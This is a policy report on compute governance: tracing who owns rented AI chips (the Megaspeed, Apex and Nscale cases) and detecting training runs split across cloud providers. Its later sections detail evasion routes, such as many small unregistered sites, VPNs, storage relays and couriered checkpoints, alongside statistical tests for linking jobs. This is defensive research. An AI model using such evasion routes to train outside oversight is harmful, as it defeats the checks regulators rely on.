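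Even with full access, a provider might learn little about the largest groups, because a company listed on a stock exchange often has no shareholder with 25%. Legal entity identifiers (LEIs) suit the task better. An LEI is a 20-character code for one company, and a global foundation publishes the codes for free, along with each company's direct and ultimate parent. A "parent" here is the company that includes the subsidiary in its group accounts. Accounting rules base that inclusion on control, so the LEI data might connect Venture to Parent, as well as Lab, Lab Asia and Sister, but would not connect Reseller. Companies may decline to name a parent for certain reasons, and many need an LEI only if they trade securities. A provider could still ask every bulk buyer for one at little cost.

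A provider can also ask customers to declare their owners and final users. A false answer may be a crime, but it can be difficult to prove. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud by false representation in a case about servers that had gone to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips. The minister K Shanmugam said the government did not know for certain whether the servers had stayed there (Fortune, *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments*, 2025). The government had to ask Malaysia and the United States for information.

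Resellers are the hardest case, since the provider has to rely on the reseller's checks. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, noted that a 2023 US executive order told the Commerce Department to make foreign resellers of American cloud services identify their customers. That order is no longer in force.

Commercial screening services combine registers, sanctions lists and news reports, so they inherit the gaps in those sources and can flag a company late. Companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List can receive American technology only under licence. The department added Apex to the list in November 2026, almost three years after Apex had signed its first known agreement for AI computing. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the listing does not name Apex's parent, so a provider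 that compared only names would still miss the connection to Alibaba.

### Megaspeed's owners and its largest known customer

Apex's supplier was Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that buys Nvidia hardware and rents it out. To Nvidia and the server makers, Megaspeed was an intermediary, like Reseller in the example.

Megaspeed was previously 7Road International, the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese gaming company. According to Thairath Online, 7Road sold it to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by the businesswoman Alice Huang, and that company sold it to a Singapore shell company in November 2023. Nvidia made Megaspeed an official partner four days later. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) identifies the new owner as Swiftdata, which was then about a month old. Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in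 2024, but a seller deciding in mid-2024 whether to accept its orders could not yet have seen the accounts showing this growth.

Company filings link Megaspeed and Swiftdata by listing the same two officers for both, but the filings were a poor guide to who ran the business. Alice Huang had given up ownership in late 2023 but was still chief executive in June 2025, when US agents and Singapore police inspected the company. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that Singapore's government described her as one of Megaspeed's key controllers. Police found insufficient evidence of offences over server purchases, but issued a warning for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down this role. When Straits Times reporters visited the registered home address of Megaspeed's sole director in October 2025, a family member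 said the director did not live there.

According to published records, Swiftdata owns all of Megaspeed, so ownership tests treat Megaspeed and Alibaba as separate customers. Megaspeed is connected to Alibaba through contracts and money. Culper Research, an investment firm that stood to profit if Nvidia's shares fell, alleged in May 2026 that Alibaba had financed Megaspeed's chip purchases through Apex. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) provides firmer evidence from corporate records. On June 18, 2024, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix pledged equipment and intellectual property to Apex as security, and the pledge was still active in November 2026.

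Singapore corporate records found by Bloomberg's journalists show that Apex signed a service agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024 and paid up to nearly $474 million in advance on the day of the pledge (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*). Customs data show Megaspeed's first imports of Nvidia chips within a week. A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that the payment was a deposit, and that young cloud companies normally wait for a guaranteed customer before they buy chips. The dates make it likely that Apex's money and the chip purchases were connected. They don't prove that Alibaba controlled Megaspeed, since a large customer might pay a deposit on the same terms.

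### What Megaspeed's internal records add

Reuters later reviewed 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) reprints Reuters' list of the largest. Two entries from March 2025 record refundable deposits from Apex of $2.12 billion and $1.52 billion, for 1,055 systems in total with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. An unnamed source had earlier told Reuters that Apex prepaid about $4.2 billion to Megaspeed and other companies, which is consistent with these deposits.

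One of the listed agreements with Apex covers 2,248 computing modules, and Speedmatrix ordered exactly 2,248 servers with Nvidia H200 chips. Reuters does not comment on the matching numbers. They suggest that Megaspeed bought those servers for Apex, although the match could be a coincidence.

Speedmatrix placed two orders for a total of 3,450 servers with H100s. At the usual eight chips per server, that makes 27,600 chips, close to the 29,000 that the running example needs to reach 10^26 operations in 100 days. Reuters could not establish which orders suppliers fulfilled, but customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia show that many chips arrived. Thairath Online gives a total of about 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion.

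The entries total $13.3 billion, but this overstates Megaspeed's business because it includes deposits, loans, amendments to earlier contracts, and about $300 million of cloud services between its Singapore and Malaysian subsidiaries. A group's computing can be overstated in the same way. If one subsidiary rents chips to another, both record the same chip-hours, and an analyst has to count those hours only once.

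The five tests would identify different customers for a company that sold hardware to Speedmatrix. Speedmatrix was the contracting party, and Swiftdata was its highest known parent. Who had effective control is debatable, because Apex had paid in advance and held security over Speedmatrix's assets. Under the benefit test, the computing would count as Alibaba's if Alibaba used it. But the internal records do not identify the final users or show any hardware reaching China, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026).

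### What the authorities have established

Governments were investigating Megaspeed before the press reported on it. The US Commerce Department opened its case in 2024, after its own monitoring for chip diversion found suspicious activity that it has not described. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. In February 2025, Singapore began a separate investigation into possible false declarations. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) stresses that no other country had requested it.

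In *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, a *New York Times* investigation published in October 2025, the former US official Aaron Bartnick said that Megaspeed's claims about its ownership were among many "red flags" that should have made Nvidia hesitate. That month, Cotton (2025), a US senator, wrote to the Commerce Department about diversion through "a network of shell companies and subsidiaries". The letter relied on a published report about Megaspeed, so it is not independent evidence.

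On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Apex and four related companies to the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" of diversion, which is a weaker claim than finding that diversion occurred. Two days later, AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026) reported that no authority had found that Megaspeed broke the rules. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) relays a separate Bloomberg report that two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Huang. That personal link does not by itself show that Megaspeed supplied the chips.

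### ByteDance and Tencent as customers of Nscale

Chinese companies could rent restricted chips abroad before the November 2026 rule, so a rental from that period does not imply that anyone broke the law. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, rented through a Singapore subsidiary called Spring. Morales (2026) reports in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* that Spring obtained the chips at an Nscale data center in Norway. Nscale, a British provider that also has a contract with Anthropic, got 73% of its 2025 revenue from Spring.

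The evidence in this case came from Nscale's own paperwork for a US stock market listing. The filings did not mention ByteDance, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer. Journalists made the connection because they knew who owned Spring. Nscale very probably knew too, since nearly any company would know who owns a customer that brings in most of its revenue. A regulator given only the contracting party's name would have had to look up its owner.

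The choice of test now affects Nscale. *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that the company must apply for a US licence to keep serving ByteDance in Norway and Iceland. If only the contracting party counted, Nscale's customer would be a Singapore company.

The *Financial Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported Nscale's other Chinese contracts. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) puts the total value of these contracts and ByteDance's at about $3 billion. Tencent is to use about 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Indonesia, but EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026) describes that lease as planned and says that the deals are at different stages.

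With reliable ownership data, Nscale could count Spring's chips in Norway together with any others it rents to ByteDance. To find out whether the jobs on those chips train the same model, it would need evidence that checkpoints or synchronisation data move between the jobs.

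## What data must move between the parts of one training run?

All the parts of a training run contribute to one model, so they have to send each other its parameters or changes to them. Parts that run in parallel exchange updates thousands of times, while parts that run in sequence pass on a checkpoint once. In the running example, with 405 billion parameters and five equal parts, each parallel site would send about 3,000 terabytes over 100 days, while a sequential handover would transfer only 5.7 terabytes. Compression can shrink the parallel traffic more than 70-fold, but the sites still have to exchange updates repeatedly.

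### What ordinary training exchanges

If two sites started from the same model and never communicated, they would produce two models, each trained on half the data. The developer could then average the two, but *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a single exchange at the end of training as suboptimal.

In ordinary data-parallel training, the sites instead exchange gradients after every step. A gradient is a list of corrections, with one number per parameter, that a site calculates from its share of a batch of text. The sites average their gradients and all apply the same result, so their copies stay identical. At two bytes per number, one gradient for the running example takes up

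405 × 10^9 parameters × 2 bytes = 810 GB

The batch size determines how often the sites send this much. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, gives 63 million tokens as the largest batch for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. At that size, the running example's 41 trillion tokens take about 651,000 steps, or one every 13.3 seconds. Each site would send 488 gigabits per second on average. The connection would have to be faster than that because the chips wait while the gradients travel. Keeping the delay to 5% would require nearly 10 terabits per second.

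A company with its own fibre-optic cable could manage this. Epoch AI analyzed a hypothetical training run for a 72-trillion-parameter model across 23 US sites, connected by a 4,800 km network. To finish each exchange in roughly 220 milliseconds, the sites would need links of 6 petabits per second, about 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimated the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. Nvidia has tried a similar approach on a smaller scale, training a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centers 1,000 km apart.

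Exchanging gradients after every step is impractical over the public internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a model of DeepSeek-V3's size would take about 5,000 years to train at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second.

### How DiLoCo reduces the exchange

DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, has an inner loop, which runs separately at each site, and an outer loop, which combines the results:

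1. Every site starts with the same parameters, θ.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for H steps. This is the inner loop, and H is often in the hundreds.
3. Each site i subtracts its new parameters from the old ones: Δ_i = θ − θ_i.
4. The sites average these differences: Δ = (Δ_1 + … + Δ_k) / k, where k is the number of sites.
5. An outer optimizer uses Δ to update θ, and every site starts the next round from the result.

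Suppose one parameter starts at 0.50, and five sites finish their inner loops with 0.44, 0.45, 0.46, 0.47 and 0.48. The average is 0.46, so Δ is 0.04. Simple averaging would set the parameter to 0.46. DiLoCo's outer optimizer also has momentum, which carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, so the parameter may move further if those rounds moved it in the same direction.

One DiLoCo exchange carries as much data as one exchange in ordinary training, according to *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (2025). DiLoCo sends less data overall because the sites exchange only once every H steps. Each site also has an optimizer state, which consists of running averages that help it set the size of each correction. According to *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), the sites keep this state between rounds,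 so they don't have to send it.

Douillard and colleagues tested the method on small models with up to 400 million parameters. In the main experiment, eight workers trained a 150-million-parameter model and exchanged updates every 500 steps, 128 times in all. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same amount of computing.

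It is less certain how rarely the sites can exchange updates. Douillard and colleagues found that perplexity rose by only 2.9% when they went from exchanging every 50 steps to every 1,000. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), also using eight workers, reports a much steeper rise, from 18.65 with an exchange every 100 steps to 22.67 with one every 500 and 28.17 with one every 1,000. Those runs used only 10 billion tokens, which may explain part of the difference. Developers want long intervals because they keep the chips busier. In the same tests, on a connection of 100 megabits per second, the chips were busy 36% of the time with an exchange every 100 steps and 74% with one every 500.

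### The traffic in the running example

The best-documented interval between exchanges comes from INTELLECT-1, the 10-billion-parameter model that many separate parties trained together. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, say that its sites trained for about 38 minutes, or 100 steps, between exchanges. In the running example, 38 minutes would cover about 170 steps, which is within the range that researchers have tested. Each site would send 810 GB per exchange:

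810 × 10^9 bytes × 8 bits / 2,280 seconds ≈ 2.8 gigabits per second

There are about 3,800 such intervals in 100 days, so each site sends roughly 3.1 petabytes in total if it sends each update to a central server and gets a combined one back. If five sites instead pass partial sums around a ring, each sends 1.6 times as much.

Developers can also compress the updates by storing each number with fewer bits (quantisation) or by sending only the most important changes and saving the rest for later rounds (sparsification). *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the builders of Covenant-72B, a model trained over the internet, compressed their updates 146-fold with negligible loss of quality. The last row of the table assumes that this factor is relative to 32-bit numbers.

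| How the sites exchange updates | Size of one update | Average rate per site | Total sent per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every step, 16-bit | 810 GB | 488 Gbit/s | 527 PB |
| Every 38 minutes, 16-bit | 810 GB | 2.8 Gbit/s | 3.1 PB |
| Every 38 minutes, 8-bit | 405 GB | 1.4 Gbit/s | 1.5 PB |
| Every 38 minutes, 4-bit | 203 GB | 0.7 Gbit/s | 0.8 PB |
| Every 38 minutes, compressed 146-fold | 11 GB | 39 Mbit/s | 42 TB |

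*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes an example calculation that gives 13.1 megabytes per second, or about 105 megabits per second, for distributed training. This rate falls between the values in the last two rows.

With the strongest compression, the total volume of updates is no longer unusual for a company that trains AI. Each site also has to obtain its share of the training data, about 8.2 trillion tokens. At four bytes per token, that is 33 terabytes, nearly as much as all the compressed updates combined. A provider that looked only at monthly totals could easily mistake one for the other. A site can download its training data once, from anywhere, but it has to send and receive updates throughout the run.

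Developers can also split the model itself, so that one site holds the first layers and another holds the rest. The sites must then pass intermediate results forward and corrections back for every token. The 405-billion-parameter Llama model represents each token with 16,384 numbers between layers. At two bytes per number, training on 41 trillion tokens would produce about 1.2 terabits per second in each direction, over 400 times the uncompressed DiLoCo traffic. According to Epoch AI, the company Pluralis has compressed such data up to 100-fold and trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way. With 100-fold compression, the running example would still need about 12 gigabits per second in each direction.

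### What a sequential handover contains

The checkpoint passed from one sequential part to the next usually includes the optimizer state, so that training can resume as if it had never stopped. A common format needs 14 bytes per parameter: two for the copy the chips compute with, four for a more precise copy, and four for each of the optimizer's two running averages.

405 × 10^9 parameters × 14 bytes ≈ 5.7 TB

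The full checkpoint is seven times the size of one uncompressed update and takes about 76 minutes to transfer at 10 gigabits per second. Five sequential parts need four handovers. A provider in the middle would see one checkpoint arrive and another leave 20 days later. A developer could instead send only the two-byte parameters, which take up 810 GB, but the next site would have to rebuild the running averages.

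Parallel division therefore produces a large amount of network traffic that repeats, while sequential division produces a small amount that may occur only once per provider. A single transfer of 5.7 terabytes has many innocent explanations. For example, companies copy checkpoints to a second location as backups, and they move finished models to the data centers that will serve users. Parallel runs involve checkpoint transfers too. When a new machine joined INTELLECT-1, it first had to copy the current state of the model from another participant, which took 30 to 60 minutes.

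It would be difficult to prevent handovers by restricting bandwidth. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of limiting the connection between groups of chips to 1 megabit per second, which is enough to answer users' questions but far too slow for training. Loading the Llama model once at that speed would take about 75 days, so the proposal allows periods of fast transfer, for instance once every 48 hours. A checkpoint could be transferred during one of these periods.

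### How far long-distance training has come

The INTELLECT-1 training run lasted 42 days in late 2024 and used up to 112 H100 chips at once. The organisers linked machines from 30 contributors on three continents over connections of 0.5 to 4 gigabits per second. They used 8-bit updates, which kept each one to about 10 GB.

| Location of the machines | Typical time per exchange | Share of time spent training |
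|---|---|---|
| United States only | 103 seconds | 95.7% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83.0% |

Distance slowed INTELLECT-1, but the delay was tolerable because exchanges were rare. The machines also sent a signal containing hardly any data to a central record every two seconds to show that they were still running, and the system dropped any machine that sent no signal for six seconds.

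Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, has since moved toward reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the scored results. For INTELLECT-2, it used more than 800 machines to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. Most of them generated attempts with a slightly outdated copy of the model while other machines did the training. The traffic is lopsided, since new parameters go out to the machines generating attempts and mostly text comes back. At two bytes per parameter, each new version of the model is about 64 GB. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, a larger project, in a single location.

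*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a much bigger model, with 72 billion parameters, trained from scratch over ordinary internet connections. Anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave during the run. The developers found the model broadly competitive with models of similar size trained in one place. According to Rahman, the machines spent 94.5% of their time computing, and the run took 4.8 × 10^23 operations. It was the largest published DiLoCo-type run when Rahman wrote in May 2026, but the running example is about 200 times larger.

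Large companies are working on the same problem for their own data centers. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google team lets sites exchange updates at different times. Each site sends pieces of its model to a central synchroniser, which combines whatever has arrived without waiting for the rest. The team trained models of up to 9 billion parameters this way on eight groups of chips, and the models scored as well on standard tests as models trained the ordinary way. The team also mixed two generations of Google's chips in one run. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

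Google's design would produce a steady stream of traffic instead of a burst every 38 minutes, because the team divided the model into 24 pieces and sent one at every step. With the same schedule, each site in the running example would send about 20 gigabits per second before compression. The sites have almost no direct contact because they communicate through the synchroniser, which needs only ordinary processors. Someone looking for connections between large GPU accounts might find none, and would have to notice that they all exchange data with the same small account.

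Estimates differ on how much splitting a run across sites reduces model quality. Epoch AI reads the DiLoCo scaling study as showing that going from one site to eight reduces quality as much as cutting the computing by a factor of 1.5. If each doubling of the number of sites has the same proportional effect, five sites would need about 37% more operations than one to reach the same quality. Google's team found no such loss with eight groups, and the scaling study suggests that larger models lose less quality. So 37% is probably too high for a 405-billion-parameter model, though nobody has published a test at that size.

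In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models. The compute used in these runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for the largest conventional runs, but Epoch AI did not expect them to catch up this decade, mainly because loosely organised groups would struggle to gather enough chips. A developer that rents thousands of GPUs from each of five providers doesn't have that problem, and its sites would have much better connections than a volunteer's home.

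### MIRI's simulation of many small sites

Rahman studied the opposite extreme, a developer that hides its hardware in many small places. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. Researchers there had proposed a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require registration of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Rahman asked whether a developer could still train a large model on clusters small enough to avoid registration.

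The study uses a simulator, not real training runs. It assumes that sites communicate at 100 megabits per second and that the developer is willing to train for about two years. For each combination of chips, sites and model size, the simulator estimates how much computing the developer would lose compared with training in one place. Most of the loss usually comes from averaging many copies of the model that have drifted apart. The simulator also adjusts for model size, because a small site can hold only a small model, which gains little from ever more training.

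| Target, after losses from distance | Number of small sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent run in one place with an ideal model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Rahman concludes that distributed training can exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold and produce models as capable as the current frontier. The claim about thresholds is well supported, and the study may even overstate the cost of exceeding them. Its targets count only the operations left after the simulator subtracts losses, whereas a compute threshold counts every operation performed. The 34 sites in the second row would perform about 2.7 × 10^25 operations. The claim about capability does not follow from the table. For $3.8 billion, the developer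 would get the equivalent of a well-planned run of 2.1 × 10^25 operations, roughly what Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, a model from 2023.

Rahman also says that the results would hold if the developer trained for only six months. But a quarter of the time gives about a quarter of the operations, so the developer would need several times as much hardware to reach the same targets. The estimates for the largest runs are also uncertain, as Rahman acknowledges, because the simulator relies on experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model and extrapolates to hundreds of times as many copies.

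The study's main proposal is to limit memory as well as speed. In DiLoCo, every site must normally hold a complete copy of the model and its optimizer state. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of fast memory, enough for 91 billion parameters at 14 bytes each. Some other chips have more memory relative to their speed, so a cluster of them can hold a much larger model while staying below the treaty's limit on computing power. Rahman would therefore also require registration of clusters with more than 1,280 GB. By the study's estimate, a developer would then need about five times as many sites for the same quality, and a 10^25 run would cost roughly 50% more. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), which summarised the research a month earlier, said the cost would nearly double.

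Rahman also recommends inspections at short notice, rewards for whistleblowers and a register of AI chips that can verify their location. These measures become more effective with more sites, because each site needs chips and technicians. Rahman rejects caps on internet speed, which would burden everyone. He expects monitoring internet traffic to help very little, since encrypted traffic of less than 40 megabits per second looks much like a household's.

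Little of this applies to a run divided among cloud providers. A site with 5,800 H100s is hundreds of times larger than the proposed registration limits, so the memory rule would not affect it. The pessimism about monitoring traffic also applies only partly, because an internet company would have to pick out the sites from millions of households, whereas a cloud provider already knows which accounts rent thousands of GPUs and can examine their connections.

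### What network records miss

Providers can keep flow records, which are log entries that list a network connection's two addresses, time and number of bytes, but not its content. A flow record of an 810 GB transfer therefore looks the same whether the data was a model update, a backup or a video archive.

The address at the other end of a connection may not show where the data ends up. INTELLECT-1's organisers connected all their machines through a virtual private network, which encrypts traffic and can pass it through intermediate servers. They did this because their software needed every machine to have an address on one private network. A customer may also leave a file in an online storage service for another account to collect later. The two accounts then never connect to each other, and the evidence of the transfer is in the storage service's access logs. Some companies could also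 use private lines. Kryś and colleagues mention that the large amount of unused fibre-optic cable in the United States, known as dark fibre, could connect distant data centers.

Data that travels on physical media leaves no flow record. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia in March with suitcases full of hard drives, which held 80 terabytes of data for training an AI model. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center, and the engineers planned to take the finished model back to China.

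The engineers were carrying training data, but a checkpoint would have been easier to carry. The running example's 5.7-terabyte checkpoint fits on a single large hard drive. Couriers could therefore handle a sequential handover, though the next site would wait a day or two. They would be too slow for a parallel run, in which about nine exchanges would fall due during a six-hour flight.

A provider may still notice a physical delivery. If several terabytes appear in a customer's storage without matching incoming traffic, the data must have arrived some other way or been produced by the customer's own machines. The provider has to measure both storage and traffic, which it may be unable to do where the customer runs its own servers and rents only the space and electricity.

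## Can timing and traffic patterns tie separate jobs together?

Timing and traffic records can link jobs that exchange data many times, if someone can compare the records from both ends. They are much weaker evidence when one part of a training run passes a checkpoint to the next. Nobody has published a test that linked real training jobs in separate cloud accounts, so support for these methods comes from arithmetic and from experiments with other kinds of network traffic.

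### What flow records show

Encryption hides the content of a transfer, but not its size, timing or next address, which the network needs to deliver the data. What a provider can infer depends mostly on where that address is.

Suppose first that two parts of the running example use the same provider. The provider knows which account used which address, so it can match each flow record to a pair of accounts. It would see about 810 GB going from one account to the other every 38 minutes, and would need little statistical analysis to conclude that the two jobs work together.

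If the second part runs at a competitor, the first provider can usually tell which company owns the address at the other end, but not which of that company's customers was using it. The competitor has the matching record, with the same two addresses and nearly the same time and byte count. Either provider could identify the pair if it had both records. Kryś and colleagues think data volumes and addresses might reveal parallel training, but that detecting it this way will be difficult unless providers share information.

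Two jobs are harder to link if they communicate through an intermediary, such as a relay or a central synchroniser, because no flow record contains both of their addresses. Each record shows only one job's traffic with the intermediary. A shared intermediary is a useful clue if it is a small server with five correspondents, but it means almost nothing if it is a storage service with a million customers. In that case, the analyst has to compare the times and volumes of the traffic.

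Ordinary training jobs download training data and copy checkpoints to backup storage. Large transfers in both directions that recur for weeks are more unusual. Seferis and Fist go too far when they argue that a training job normally has no reason to exchange data with the outside world, so a job that does is suspicious.

Some records are also too coarse. *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of a cluster used to develop language models, found that readings from byte counters on network switches could not be attributed to individual jobs, because each counter adds up all the traffic passing through it. One job's apparent traffic included that of a six-machine job nearby. The counters reported only once every 60 seconds, which smoothed out bursts shorter than a second. Readings a minute apart are frequent enough to detect an exchange every 38 minutes, but only if the provider can separate the accounts'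 traffic.

### What the parts of one run do together

Parts of a parallel run should start at about the same time, but many unrelated jobs start then too. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a training service at Alibaba Cloud that creates about 2,000 containers a minute at peak hours. A container is a package of software that runs on part of a machine, and a large job uses hundreds. Within one job, the last container can start up to ten minutes after the first. An analyst who allowed for that delay at peak hours would find about 20,000 containers starting in the same ten minutes.

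Pauses are better evidence because hardware fails at unpredictable times. *Mycroft* (2025) cites a Meta training effort with more than 105 restarts, an average of 1.25 incidents a day. At that rate, a job would stop about 125 times in 100 days. If the sites wait for one another, a failure at one leaves the others idle at their next exchange, at most 38 minutes later. A site in the same training run would therefore share most of the 125 stops. An unrelated job with the same failure rate would stop in the 38 minutes after a given failure only about 3% of the time, or roughly four times in 100 days.

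Seferis and Fist expect the exchanges to come at regular intervals, which would make them recognisable. Real intervals vary, however. In *Holmes*, Yao, Hu and colleagues measured training on tens of thousands of GPUs and found that some steps took more than twice as long as normal. This variation helps an analyst link jobs, because two sites that wait for each other will share the same delays and unrelated jobs will not.

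In a sequential run, the main clue is that one job begins soon after a checkpoint leaves another. The new job should also receive about as much data as the earlier one sent.

### Measuring a match

To compare two jobs, an analyst can count the bytes that each one sends in every minute, which gives two lists of numbers called time series. Cross-correlation measures how well the two series match when one of them is shifted by a lag, δ:

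r(δ) = Σ (x_t − x̄)(y_(t+δ) − ȳ) / (n × s_x × s_y)

Here x_t is the first job's traffic in minute t, and y_(t+δ) is the second job's traffic δ minutes later. The averages are x̄ and ȳ, the standard deviations are s_x and s_y, and n is the number of minutes compared. If both jobs are busier than usual in the same minutes, the products are positive and r approaches 1. If their traffic is unrelated, r should be near 0.

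If r is high at a positive lag, the second job follows the first. Suppose job A sends bursts at the minutes listed below, and job B sends a burst two minutes after each one.

| Pattern | Bursts from A (minute) | Bursts from B (minute) | Matches at a lag of 2 | Matches at a lag of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven intervals | 3, 41, 83, 120 | 5, 43, 85, 122 | 4 | 1 |
| Exactly 38 minutes | 3, 41, 79, 117 | 5, 43, 81, 119 | 4 | 3 |

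The bursts match well at only one lag when the intervals are uneven, but when every interval is exactly 38 minutes, they match again each time the analyst shifts B by another 38 minutes. The fourth match at a lag of 40 is missing only because the example ends too soon. Two unrelated jobs that both exchange data exactly every 38 minutes would therefore look highly correlated at some lag.

### Testing a match against chance

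A high correlation means little until the analyst knows how high it would be for unrelated jobs. Randomly shuffling the minutes of one series and recalculating the correlation many times gives too low an estimate, because shuffling destroys the rhythm within the series. Yuan and Shou (2024), in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, explain that this produces too many false positives.

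The analyst shifts job B's whole series by a random number of minutes, which keeps its rhythm intact, then recalculates the correlation and repeats this for many shifts. If K of the N shifted series match at least as well as the real one, the usual estimate of the probability of such a match by chance is (K + 1) / (N + 1).

That formula assumes that the shifted series are independent, but a shift of 500 minutes gives nearly the same series as a shift of 501. Yuan and Shou correct for this with a version they call the truncated time-shift test:

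1. Remove r minutes from each end of job A's series.
2. Compare what remains with job B's series at every shift from −r to +r.
3. Count the shifts, including zero, at which the match is at least as good as at zero. Call this number B.
4. Divide B by r + 1.

If the result is 0.01 or less, the analyst can call the match real with at most a 1% risk of a false positive. This guarantee requires at least one series to be stationary, meaning its statistical behaviour stays the same over time, so the analyst should leave out the start and end of each job. An analyst who searches several lags for the best match must also search the same lags in every shifted series, or the comparison is unfair.

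For two 100-day jobs, each series has 144,000 minutes. If the analyst removes ten days from each end, r is 14,400. If the real alignment matches better than every shift, the result is 1/14,401, or about 0.00007. If both jobs have a perfect 38-minute rhythm, 757 of the shifts match equally well, and the result is 757/14,401, or about 0.05. A perfectly regular rhythm is therefore weak evidence, however many bursts there are.

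### Fifty million pairs

An error rate of 0.00007 would be excellent for a single suspected pair. But an analyst who starts without a suspect has to compare every job with every other. Among 10,000 jobs there are

10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000 pairs

so a false-match rate of one in 10,000 would produce about 5,000 false links. Suppose 50 training runs are each divided into five parts. Each of these runs contains ten pairs, which makes 500 true pairs in total. Even if the test found them all, only one in eleven of the reported links would be correct.

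| Jobs compared | Pairs | False links at 1 in 10,000 | False links at 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 19,900 | 2 | 0.002 |
| 2,000 | 1,999,000 | 200 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 5,000 | 5 |

The easiest improvement is to compare fewer jobs. Each parallel part in the running example uses 5,800 chips, so ten thousand jobs of that size would need 58 million. Alibaba's service had about 2,000 training jobs running at once on some 40,000 GPUs, enough for only six jobs of that size. A provider looking for such parts could ignore nearly all of its customers.

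Looking for groups of jobs that all match one another can also reduce false matches. If false matches are independent, the chance that three unrelated jobs all match is one in a trillion. There are about 167 billion possible groups of three among 10,000 jobs, so the analyst should expect only 0.17 false groups, compared with 5,000 false pairs. But false matches are often not independent, because one event that affects many customers can produce a large false group, just as a reseller's bank account can link all of its clients.

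### Many exchanges or one handover

Each site in the running example takes part in about 3,800 exchanges over 100 days. The time of one exchange largely predicts the time of the next, so these are not 3,800 independent pieces of evidence. According to *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series*, a single pair of time series like these contains information from only one trial.

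A cautious analyst can use widely spaced checks instead. Suppose each interval varies randomly by about a minute. After five days, the exchanges of two unrelated jobs will have drifted enough that their earlier alignment no longer matters, and the chance that they fall in the same minute is about 1 in 38. About one in 79 million unrelated pairs would pass five such checks by chance, so the expected number of false links among the 50 million pairs is 0.6. With ten checks, the chance of any false link among them is less than one in 100 million. A 100-day run allows about 20 checks, so the analyst can tolerate some missing or blurred exchanges.

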